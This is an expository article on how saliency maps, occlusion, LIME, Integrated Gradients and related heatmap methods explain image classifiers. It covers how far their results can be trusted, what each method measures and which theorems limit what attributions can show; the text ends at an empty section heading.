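# The reliability of saliency, occlusion and LIME explanations of image classifiers

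## How heatmaps are made and what reliability means

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a number, called a class score, for each category on a fixed list, such as husky, tennis ball or acoustic guitar. The category with the highest score becomes the label. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training on labelled pictures sets. Nobody can work out the reason for a prediction by reading millions of weights, so researchers often explain single predictions with a heatmap, also called a saliency map or an attribution map. A heatmap is an image-sized map of importance scores for one prediction, usually laid over the picture in colour. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it is computed after training and does not change the classifier.

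A heatmap that highlights the dog's face in a photograph seems to show why the classifier chose its label. Whether it does depends on how the heatmap was made, and the methods in use compute quite different things.

### What question a heatmap answers

A network gives each class $c$ a score $S_c(x)$ on image $x$, and the label is $\operatorname{argmax}_c S_c(x)$, the class with the largest score. Networks usually also turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, and a heatmap can explain either the score or the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw score, because lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability. Other methods described below use the probability, so two heatmaps of the same prediction may explain different quantities.

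Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a classifier and an image with $d$ features and returns $d$ importance scores. They point out that infinitely many sets of scores are possible, because there are $d$ unknowns and only one prediction, and that "importance" has no rigorous definition that would pick one. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, find no consensus on what saliency maps should tell users, and they distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture may answer the second question without explaining why the animal is a dog and not a cat.

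### Maps computed from derivatives

The gradient map starts from an easy case. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel counts. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but very close to one particular image $x_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score:

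$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives of the class score with respect to all the pixel values. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value. A bright spot in the map marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the score a lot.

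A gradient map can miss the effect of larger changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU (a rectified linear unit, the most common building block of these networks) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so the gradient map gives no importance to the only input.

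Raw gradient maps are also speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, tracked the derivatives at one pixel while changing an image too slightly for a person to see, and the values fluctuated widely. The speckle might show how the network works or might be an accident of the local derivatives, and the map alone is not enough to tell which.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact, apart from its sign, when the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. But if zero stands for black, a black pixel always gets zero importance, even if the network relies on it. Smilkov and colleagues observe that the map for a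 black ball on a white background can therefore never highlight the ball.

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an image that stands for "no information" (usually all black), and moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

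For the same flat function, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is exactly the rise in the output. The scores always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They found that when a computer replaces the integral with a sum, 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5%, and they advise users to check the total against the difference in scores. Users still have to choose the baseline. Black images and images of pure noise both contain no object, but black may give cleaner pictures of edges. With a black baseline, though, the black ball stays invisible here too.

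SmoothGrad is a remedy for the speckle. It adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map $M_c$, repeats this $n$ times and averages:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues got their best pictures with $\sigma$ at 10 to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by eye because they had no ground truth. One of their two criteria was visual coherence, meaning highlights on the object and none on the background, but this only measures whether a map looks right. The other was whether the highlights move from a monkey to a spoon when the map is made for the spoon, which tests the method at least somewhat.

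Display choices also affect what a reader sees. The same paper recommends capping extreme values, for instance at the 99th percentile, because a few outliers can otherwise turn the rest of the map black. It also reports that taking absolute values made clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but that the sign of the values carried useful information on handwritten digits.

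Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative on the forward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, block it also wherever the backward signal is negative. With $z_i$ for the unit's input and $R_i$ for the signal arriving from the layer above, what passes down is

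$$\mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\cdot \mathbf{1}[R_i > 0]\cdot R_i$$

Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures, but Springenberg and colleagues, who introduced it, note that it does not compute a true gradient. It also discards negative signals, and so loses the evidence against a class.

Grad-CAM works near the end of the network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter $k$ leaves behind a feature map $A^k$, a coarse grid of numbers that records where the filter's pattern turned up. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the derivative of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get one weight per feature map, then add up the weighted maps and drop whatever is negative:

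$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In VGG, an older standard network, Grad-CAM's grid has 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block 16 pixels across, and software enlarges the grid by interpolation, which produces the soft round blobs. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps that differ between classes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for both classes, while Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the cat class and the dog for the dog class. Multiplying the two maps together gives Guided Grad-CAM, which has the fine lines of guided backpropagation and the rough location of Grad-CAM.

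### Maps computed by covering parts of the image

Occlusion needs no derivatives at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The importance of a region $R$ is the fall in the score when something else fills it:

$$O_R = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } R \text{ covered})$$

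In one occlusion test, a grey square moves across a photograph of a dog and a tennis ball. When the square hides the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply and the label changes to "tennis ball". The experimenter chooses the square's size, how far it moves each time, and the fill value, which is whatever replaces the hidden region. This test uses grey, but others use black, a blur or the mean colour.

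LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, covers many regions at once and leaves it to a regression to sort out the credit. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the image version with the software's default settings:

1. Cut the image into $d$ superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, with a segmentation algorithm named quickshift.
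2. Make 1,000 copies of the image. In each copy, switch every superpixel on or off by the toss of a fair coin, and write the results down as a string of ones and zeros, $z_i$. A superpixel that is off takes on its own mean colour.
3. Run the classifier on every copy to get a score $y_i$.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, $\pi_i = \exp\!\big(-d_{\cos}(\mathbf{1}, z_i)^2 / 2\nu^2\big)$, where $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance between $z_i$ and a string of all ones, and $\nu = 0.25$.
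5. Fit a linear model by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients: choose $\beta$ to minimise $\sum_i \pi_i (y_i - \beta^\top z_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$.

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the importance of superpixel $j$. By default the software shows only the superpixels with the highest coefficients. The user decides how many to show, and *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) notes that LIME offers no rule for choosing the number. Colouring every superpixel by its coefficient gives a full heatmap, in which only the ratios between coefficients matter.

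The weights in step 4 depend only on the share of superpixels that are hidden. A copy with half of them hidden has a weight of 0.50, and one with three quarters hidden has 0.14. When there are a hundred superpixels, coin tosses hide close to half of them in nearly every copy, so copies that closely resemble the original hardly ever occur. The method is therefore "local" only in a loose sense. *GLIME* (2023) writes LIME's real target as an average over all $2^d$ possible masks, which any single run estimates from a sample of 1,000 copies.

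LIME software versions also differ. The original paper's method greyed out superpixels and selected a small number of them in a separate step before fitting. Writing only "we used LIME" in a report therefore leaves several settings unknown.

LIME does have something that the other methods lack, a built-in measure of how badly it may be failing. The linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the classifier, and one can check how well it reproduces the scores it was fitted to:

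$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's value for copy $i$ and $\bar y$ is the weighted mean score. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit, and a value near 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the mean. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of this kind, since a strongly non-linear classifier may have no faithful linear explanation. They also noted that patches cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

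In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert (2020) sorts 26 methods, including LIME, by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise the effect. According to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), occlusion and image LIME differ in how they remove features and how they summarise the effect. The difference in how they summarise is enough to make them contradict each other, even on a classifier that anyone can understand completely.

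### Two patches, two correct answers

Suppose a classifier looks for a dog and the picture contains two patches that each give the dog away, A and B. The score is 1 if A or B is visible and 0 otherwise. There are four possible masks:

| Patch A | Patch B | Score | LIME surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 1 | 1.25 |
| visible | hidden | 1 | 0.75 |
| hidden | visible | 1 | 0.75 |
| hidden | hidden | 0 | 0.25 |

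Occlusion covers one patch at a time. Hiding A leaves B visible, so the score stays at 1 and A's value in the heatmap is $1 - 1 = 0$. B's value is 0 for the same reason, so the heatmap is blank.

LIME with independent half-probability masks uses all four rows equally often. Let the copies have equal weights, and leave out the small ridge penalty. For that case Garreau and Mardaoui derive a simple formula, in which $f$ is the score and $z_j = 1$ means that patch $j$ is visible:

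$$\beta_j = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)$$

The score is always 1 when A is visible and averages 3/4 over the four rows, so A gets $2(1 - 3/4) = 0.5$, and B gets the same.

Both computations are correct, but their results can be misread. Occlusion measures how much the score drops when one patch is hidden and the rest of the image stays visible. LIME measures how much a patch adds to the score on average when each of the other patches is shown or hidden with equal probability. It would be wrong to conclude from the blank occlusion map that the classifier ignores both patches, or from LIME's 0.5 that hiding A would halve the score.

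The linear model in the surrogate column only roughly matches the classifier. It gives the intact picture a score of 1.25, which the classifier never produces, and its $R^2$ is 2/3.

If the score is instead 1 only when both patches are visible, occlusion gives each patch 1, since hiding either one drops the score to 0. LIME gives each patch $2(1/2 - 1/4) = 0.5$, with the same $R^2$, so its map is identical to the one it produced when either patch was enough. (This is the two-patch case of a result by Garreau and Mardaoui: if a detector needs $p$ superpixels together, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$.) Occlusion produces different maps for these two rules, but it gives 0 both to a patch that has a backup and to a patch that has no effect.

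The same problem arises with methods that don't cover up parts of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input along the whole path from the baseline and so determines the output. A method from economics switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who propose Integrated Gradients in the same paper, write that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

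Redundant evidence can also shrink the credit each input gets. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which either of two inputs can drive an output to 1, where it levels off. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares a network's activity with its activity on a reference input. It gives 0.5 to one strong input acting alone, but only 0.25 to each when both are strong. Explaining the raw score, before the levelling off is applied, gives each strong input 100 in both cases, so it matters whether a map explains the raw score or the probability.

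### Four things that "reliable" can mean

People who call a heatmap reliable may have any of four properties in mind.

Faithfulness is how well the map marks what the classifier in fact uses. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, call it fidelity, and they found that the usual numerical scores for it can themselves be statistically unreliable. Plausibility is how well the map matches what a person thinks should matter. Stability is how little the map changes when something that should not matter changes, such as the random numbers in LIME or an invisible amount of noise in the image. Sensitivity is how much it changes when something that should matter does: the model, the training labels or the class under explanation. (Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for a different requirement, that an input which alone changes the prediction must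 get some credit.)

A map can have any one of these without the other three. The cases below are artificial, and each has exactly one.

| Heatmap | The one property it has |
|---|---|
| The same grey everywhere, for every image and every network | Stability |
| An outline of the dog's head if the pixel values add up to an even number, of its tail if odd, drawn without consulting the network | Plausibility |
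| Random noise, with the network's weights, the class and the exact pixel values as its seed | Sensitivity |
| The corner that a network really uses, where the network reads the left corner if the pixel sum is even and the right if odd, and its replacement follows the same rule | Faithfulness |

The map in the last row is correct, even though it shifts when one pixel changes by one step and highlights a corner that no person would choose. An unstable map can be accurate if the classifier itself is unstable. The map also stays the same when someone swaps in the other network, because the two networks use the same evidence. Stability and sensitivity are therefore indirect evidence about faithfulness, and interpreting them requires knowing whether the classifier's own behaviour changed.

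Real methods come close to some of these rows. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several published kinds of heatmap with the output of an edge detector, a routine that traces outlines without using a trained network, and they looked strikingly similar. An edge detector's picture is plausible and fairly stable, but it contains no information about any classifier. This concern led to the paper's randomisation tests, which scramble a network's weights or training labels to see whether the map changes. Readers may also accept a plausible map simply because it matches what they expected.

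Maps can also be stable across random starts but not across network designs. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several designs to predict how authentic people find an image, ten times each from different random starts. Among the designs that predicted well and did not simply track image quality, each design's ten maps for an image typically resembled each other. Maps from different designs agreed only weakly, even where the predictions were about equally good. Agreement figures alone cannot show whether each design really uses its own cues, in which case all the maps could be faithful, or whether the maps reflect quirks of the designs.

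### Measuring how alike two heatmaps are

Stability and sensitivity both come down to comparing two maps, and studies mostly do this with one of three measures.

Spearman rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and correlates the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ pixels without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

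The rank correlation between two heatmaps is 1 if their scores are in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Some studies take absolute values of the scores first, which treats evidence for a class the same as evidence against it.

Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from the study of image quality. It compares the two maps window by window on their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, and then averages over the windows:

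$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Unlike the rank correlation, SSIM depends on which pixels are neighbours.

Top-pixel overlap compares only the highest-scoring pixels of two maps, say the top 10% of each. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are these two sets of pixels, the overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either, $|T_1 \cap T_2| / |T_1 \cup T_2|$. This fraction is also called the Jaccard index or intersection over union. Two random choices of 10% would score about 0.05.

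These measures can disagree completely. As an example, we can change a toy map of ten pixels, with scores 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, in four ways and compare each result with the original. We compute SSIM over all ten pixels as one window, without its small constants, and compute the overlap from the top two pixels.

| Change to the map | Spearman | SSIM | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the top two scores with the next two | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
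| Keep the top two, reverse the order of the other eight | −0.02 | −0.02 | 1 |
| Raise every score to the fourth power | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Reverse every sign | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who reported only the first column would conclude that the maps in the first pair are nearly the same, but a user who looked at the two brightest spots in each would see nothing in common. The reverse is true in the second row. The surprising result in the last row follows from the formula, because the means and the covariance both change sign and the two minus signs cancel.

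The choice of similarity measure also matters for full-sized maps. When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights, the SSIM and absolute-value rank correlation of its Integrated Gradients maps with the original maps stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. In a similar test, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that scrambling the final classification layer made rank correlation fall more steeply than ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the same maps.

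A low SSIM value can also mislead. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that the expected size of the SSIM between two maps is smallest when one is random noise uncorrelated with the other. A method that produces noisy maps will therefore appear to respond strongly to any change in the network, and SSIM alone cannot distinguish this from a real response.

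## What mathematics says a heatmap can and cannot show

Comparing two heatmaps can show that they differ, but not what either one reveals about the classifier. Since 2018 researchers have proved several results about what heatmaps can reveal. Some hold for every network in a large family and others only for networks with random weights, so each result's assumptions determine which classifiers it applies to.

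### Identical predictions, different gradient maps

The softmax function uses only the differences between class scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show what this means for gradient maps. Take any smooth function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every class score, so that $\tilde S_k = S_k + g$. Then

$$\tilde P_c = \frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \nabla \tilde S_c = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

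Every probability stays the same on every image, while the gradient map gains an extra term that can be anything at all.

Suppose a classifier scores two-pixel images for two classes, with $S_1 = 2x_1$ and $S_2 = 0$. The gradient map for class 1 is 2 at the first pixel and 0 at the second. Adding $g = 5x_2 - 2x_1$ to both scores changes them to $5x_2$ and $5x_2 - 2x_1$. Their difference is still $2x_1$, so no prediction changes. But the map for class 1 is now 0 at the first pixel and 5 at the second, even though the predictions still depend only on the first.

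Taking the gradient of the probability instead removes the problem:

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k\Big)$$

Adding $g$ puts $\nabla g - \nabla g \sum_k P_k$ inside the bracket, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the derivative of the probability is $2P_1(1-P_1)$ with respect to $x_1$ and zero with respect to $x_2$ in both versions of the network. Adding $g$ also leaves the gradient of the difference between two class scores unchanged, because the two $\nabla g$ terms cancel.

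The probability's gradient, however, is very small when the network is confident. At $P_1 = 0.999$ it is only about 0.002, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random traces of training can swamp values this small. They also add a tiny, very rapid ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability. The ripple changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but it can change each pixel's derivative by $m\epsilon$, which grows without limit as $m$ increases. Two classifiers that behave almost identically can therefore have very different gradients, whichever quantity the map explains.

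The argument also applies to methods other than plain gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies it to Grad-CAM on VGG19. After the alteration, the heatmaps computed from raw scores were badly distorted, while those computed from probabilities had not changed. Occlusion on raw scores is vulnerable too, because covering a region also changes $g$.

These results prove that someone could build a misleading network, but not that ordinary training produces one, and ordinary gradient maps do tend to highlight sensible places. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because $e^{S_c(x)}$ can be read as a rough measure of how typical $x$ is among images of class $c$, so the gradient points towards more typical images. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a penalty that made this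 measure match the real images more closely. The gradient maps became cleaner and better at picking out pixels the classifier could do without, though accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the measure the other way made the maps noisier and reduced accuracy to 74.9%. A clean gradient map may therefore partly reflect how well the network has learned what dogs look like, rather than how it tells dogs from cats. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using gradients of raw scores.

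### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyses a more specific fault of guided backpropagation, using a small untrained network. The network has one layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a last layer that adds up the results into class scores. All its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

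Consider one small patch $y$ of the image. A filter $w$ fires on it if $w^\top y > 0$, and only filters that fire contribute to the map. Split each of these filters into a part along $y$ and a part at right angles to it. The parts at right angles point in all directions and average out to zero. The parts along $y$ are all positive, since otherwise the filter would not have fired. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w^\top y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

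The average of the filters that fire on an image patch is a copy of that patch. In the true gradient, the last layer multiplies these filters by weights that are as often negative as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the copies add up. Putting every patch back in its place then approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the user asked about.

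The proof requires that the network have many filters and that the image patches have roughly equal overall strength. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand colour filters, each three pixels wide, keep the error below 0.1. The patches must also be small. In their experiments, a random network with 64 local filters reproduced the picture better than one with 70,000 units that each took the whole image as input.

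For trained networks, Nie and colleagues offer an approximation rather than a theorem. Learned filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the map recovers only part of the image. In a trained VGG-16, the weights leading into different units of the first fully connected layer had very similar distributions. Nie and colleagues argue from this that the choice of class hardly affects the map, and experiments that scramble the late layers support this.

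Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove something similar for a family of related methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed. One common version of LRP shares out positive contributions only, and so do Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $C = u\gamma^\top$ for two fixed vectors $u$ and $\gamma$. For any starting signal $v$,

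$$Cv = (\gamma^\top v)\,u$$

The class being explained affects the heatmap only through $v$, which only sets the overall strength of a fixed picture $u$. Display software rescales that strength anyway.

Two different signals can become almost identical within a few layers. Suppose a signal has two components, and every layer keeps 60% of each component and passes 40% to the other. After five layers, a signal that starts as (1, 0), for "cat", becomes (0.50016, 0.49984), and one that starts as (0, 1), for "dog", becomes (0.49984, 0.50016).

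The theorem requires that the matrices converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. A real network has finitely many layers, so the product of its matrices only gets near rank 1. To measure how near, Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random signals back from the last layer of several trained networks. For most of the methods they tested, the two signals became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Where filters cover a single position, signals from different positions do not mix, and a late layer can still brighten one region relative to another.

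Negative values can prevent the collapse. DeepLIFT avoids it by letting positive and negative contributions influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that feature, DeepLIFT collapsed too. Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME do not have this problem. The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because the way that method handles negative signals is not a matrix multiplication. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) covers both guided backpropagation and the LRP family with one theory, which has milder assumptions and is based on how closely the map lines up with the input. Under this theory, changing the weights does alter the map if the change destroys that alignment.

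### What each method approximates

The methods that survive these objections still disagree with one another, as occlusion and LIME did on the picture with two redundant patches. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain why. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the classifier on altered copies of the image. The methods differ in the copies they use and in what the linear model has to match. Five of the eight are:

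| Method | Altered copies | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | The image with vanishingly little noise | Derivatives |
| SmoothGrad | The image with visible random noise | Derivatives |
| Integrated Gradients | The image faded evenly towards black | Derivatives |
| Occlusion | The image with one region changed | Scores |
| LIME | The image with many regions hidden at random | Scores |

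Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT do not fit this scheme, and LIME fits only loosely because its linear model takes masks as input instead of pixels.

Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits the classifier on one set of copies, there is another set on which its worst error is at least $d$. This is because the explanation must be off by at least $d$ on some input, so its worst error is at least $d$ on any set of copies that contains that input.

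The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The input on which a method does poorly may look nothing like a photograph, and if the classifier is linear, then $d = 0$ and the theorem rules nothing out. But it does show that no heatmap method is best in general. A gradient map, however accurate, describes the effect of tiny changes in brightness, so someone who wants to know what happens when an object disappears needs copies of the image with the object missing.

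For LIME, Garreau and Mardaoui work out what the coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. If the classifier's output never exceeds $M$ in size, there are $d$ superpixels and the kernel width is $\nu$, then the coefficients come within $\epsilon$ of a fixed limit, with probability at least $1-\eta$, once the number of copies $n$ reaches some constant times

$$\max(M, M^2)\,\epsilon^{-2}\, d^{7}\, e^{4/\nu^2} \log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

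With the default $\nu = 0.25$ and 100 superpixels, $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$ alone is about $6 \times 10^{41}$. The theorem therefore proves that a limit exists, but does not tell a user whether the default 1,000 copies come close to it. (The bound is sufficient, and far fewer may do. How much repeated runs vary is a matter for measurement.)

The limit is easy to work out when the classifier is a weighted sum of pixels, $f(x) = \sum_u w_u x_u$. Write $\bar x_u$ for the fill value of pixel $u$. Switching superpixel $j$ on changes the score by the same amount whatever the other superpixels do, so the regression recovers exactly that amount:

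$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in \text{superpixel } j} w_u\,(x_u - \bar x_u)$$

Summing Integrated Gradients scores over the superpixel, with the fill image as baseline, gives the same result. Garreau and Mardaoui found that the two methods give similar results for classifiers that respond smoothly to their inputs.

The formula also implies that LIME can give zero weight to a superpixel the classifier relies on. LIME's default fill is the superpixel's own mean colour, so a uniformly blue patch of sky has $x_u = \bar x_u$ everywhere and therefore $\beta_j = 0$, even for a classifier that recognises aeroplanes by the sky. Garreau and Mardaoui note the same risk for classifiers in general whenever the fill is close to what it replaces.

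### Questions that attribution scores cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a high score from Integrated Gradients or SHAP does not, in general, imply that changing the pixel would change the prediction, although people commonly read it that way. SHAP is a version of the every-possible-order method from economics that usually takes the training data as its baseline. Both methods are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the output minus its average on the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

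For a model with only one input, completeness leaves no freedom. The input must get $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. Take a pixel of brightness 0.5, a black baseline and three possible models:

| How the score depends on brightness | Attribution | Effect of brightening the pixel slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the brightness | 0.5 | Score rises |
| Climbs from 0 to 0.5 at brightness 0.4, then stays flat | 0.5 | No effect |
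| Climbs from 0 to 0.6 at brightness 0.4, then falls by 0.1 for each further 0.1 | 0.5 | Score falls |

The attribution depends on how the model behaves between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the image, but the reader is asking about its behaviour in the neighbourhood. The example extends to images with many pixels by linearity, because a rich class of models includes some in which only this pixel affects the output. Changing the function outside the neighbourhood can also give the pixel any other attribution without changing the local behaviour.

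Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on tests. Suppose a user looks at the attribution and decides between two possible behaviours of the model near the image. In the worst case over the models in the class, the rate of correct detections cannot exceed the rate of false alarms, which is what a coin toss achieves. They apply this to three questions:

- **Local sensitivity:** does a very small change to the feature move the output noticeably?
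- **Recourse:** over a given range, does raising the feature increase the output more, on average, than lowering it? An applicant for a loan might ask this about income.
- **Spurious features:** does the output stay put as the feature varies over a range, or does it move by at least some amount $\epsilon$? One might ask this about a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem has two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood, which a black baseline does for any pixel that is not nearly black. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. The theorem does not cover plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always gives the right answer to the first question if the change is small enough.

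A worst case over all networks need not resemble a trained one, so they also trained ten networks on each of three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs) and asked the recourse and spurious-feature questions about single pixels. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to guessing. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. This is fairly strong evidence against reading individual pixels. It is weaker evidence about regions, which are what people usually look at in a heatmap, and the version of LIME tested added noise to pixels instead of hiding superpixels.

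Their way out is to decide on the question first and then put it to the model directly. To learn whether a watermark matters, change the watermark many times and look at the output. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, then $n$ random trials over a range of size $\delta$ never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real effect of size $\epsilon$ with probability

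$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

For a watermark of ten pixels, changes of 5% and an effect of 1%, about 20,000 runs of the model give a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels if they can all vary independently. Occlusion is a test of this type that needs few runs, but it reliably shows only what happens when a particular region turns grey.

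The later paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines what a user must already know for an explanation to help. It represents the user's knowledge as a set of functions the classifier might be, and counts an explanation as informative if it narrows that set. Common post-hoc explanations do not narrow it when the user assumes little or nothing about the classifier. They become informative once the user can assume that the classifier is simple or robust, but the evidence for that assumption must come from somewhere other than the heatmap.

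*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two equally good models use correlated features A and B, but one relies mostly on A and the other mostly on B. A faithful ranking must put A first for one model and B first for the other, so it is not stable across models. The worked cases are decision trees and linear models. Neighbouring pixels are also highly correlated, so the result may well apply to image classifiers, but that depends on whether retrained networks actually switch from relying on one pixel to relying on its neighbour.

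### Features that help without being related to the label

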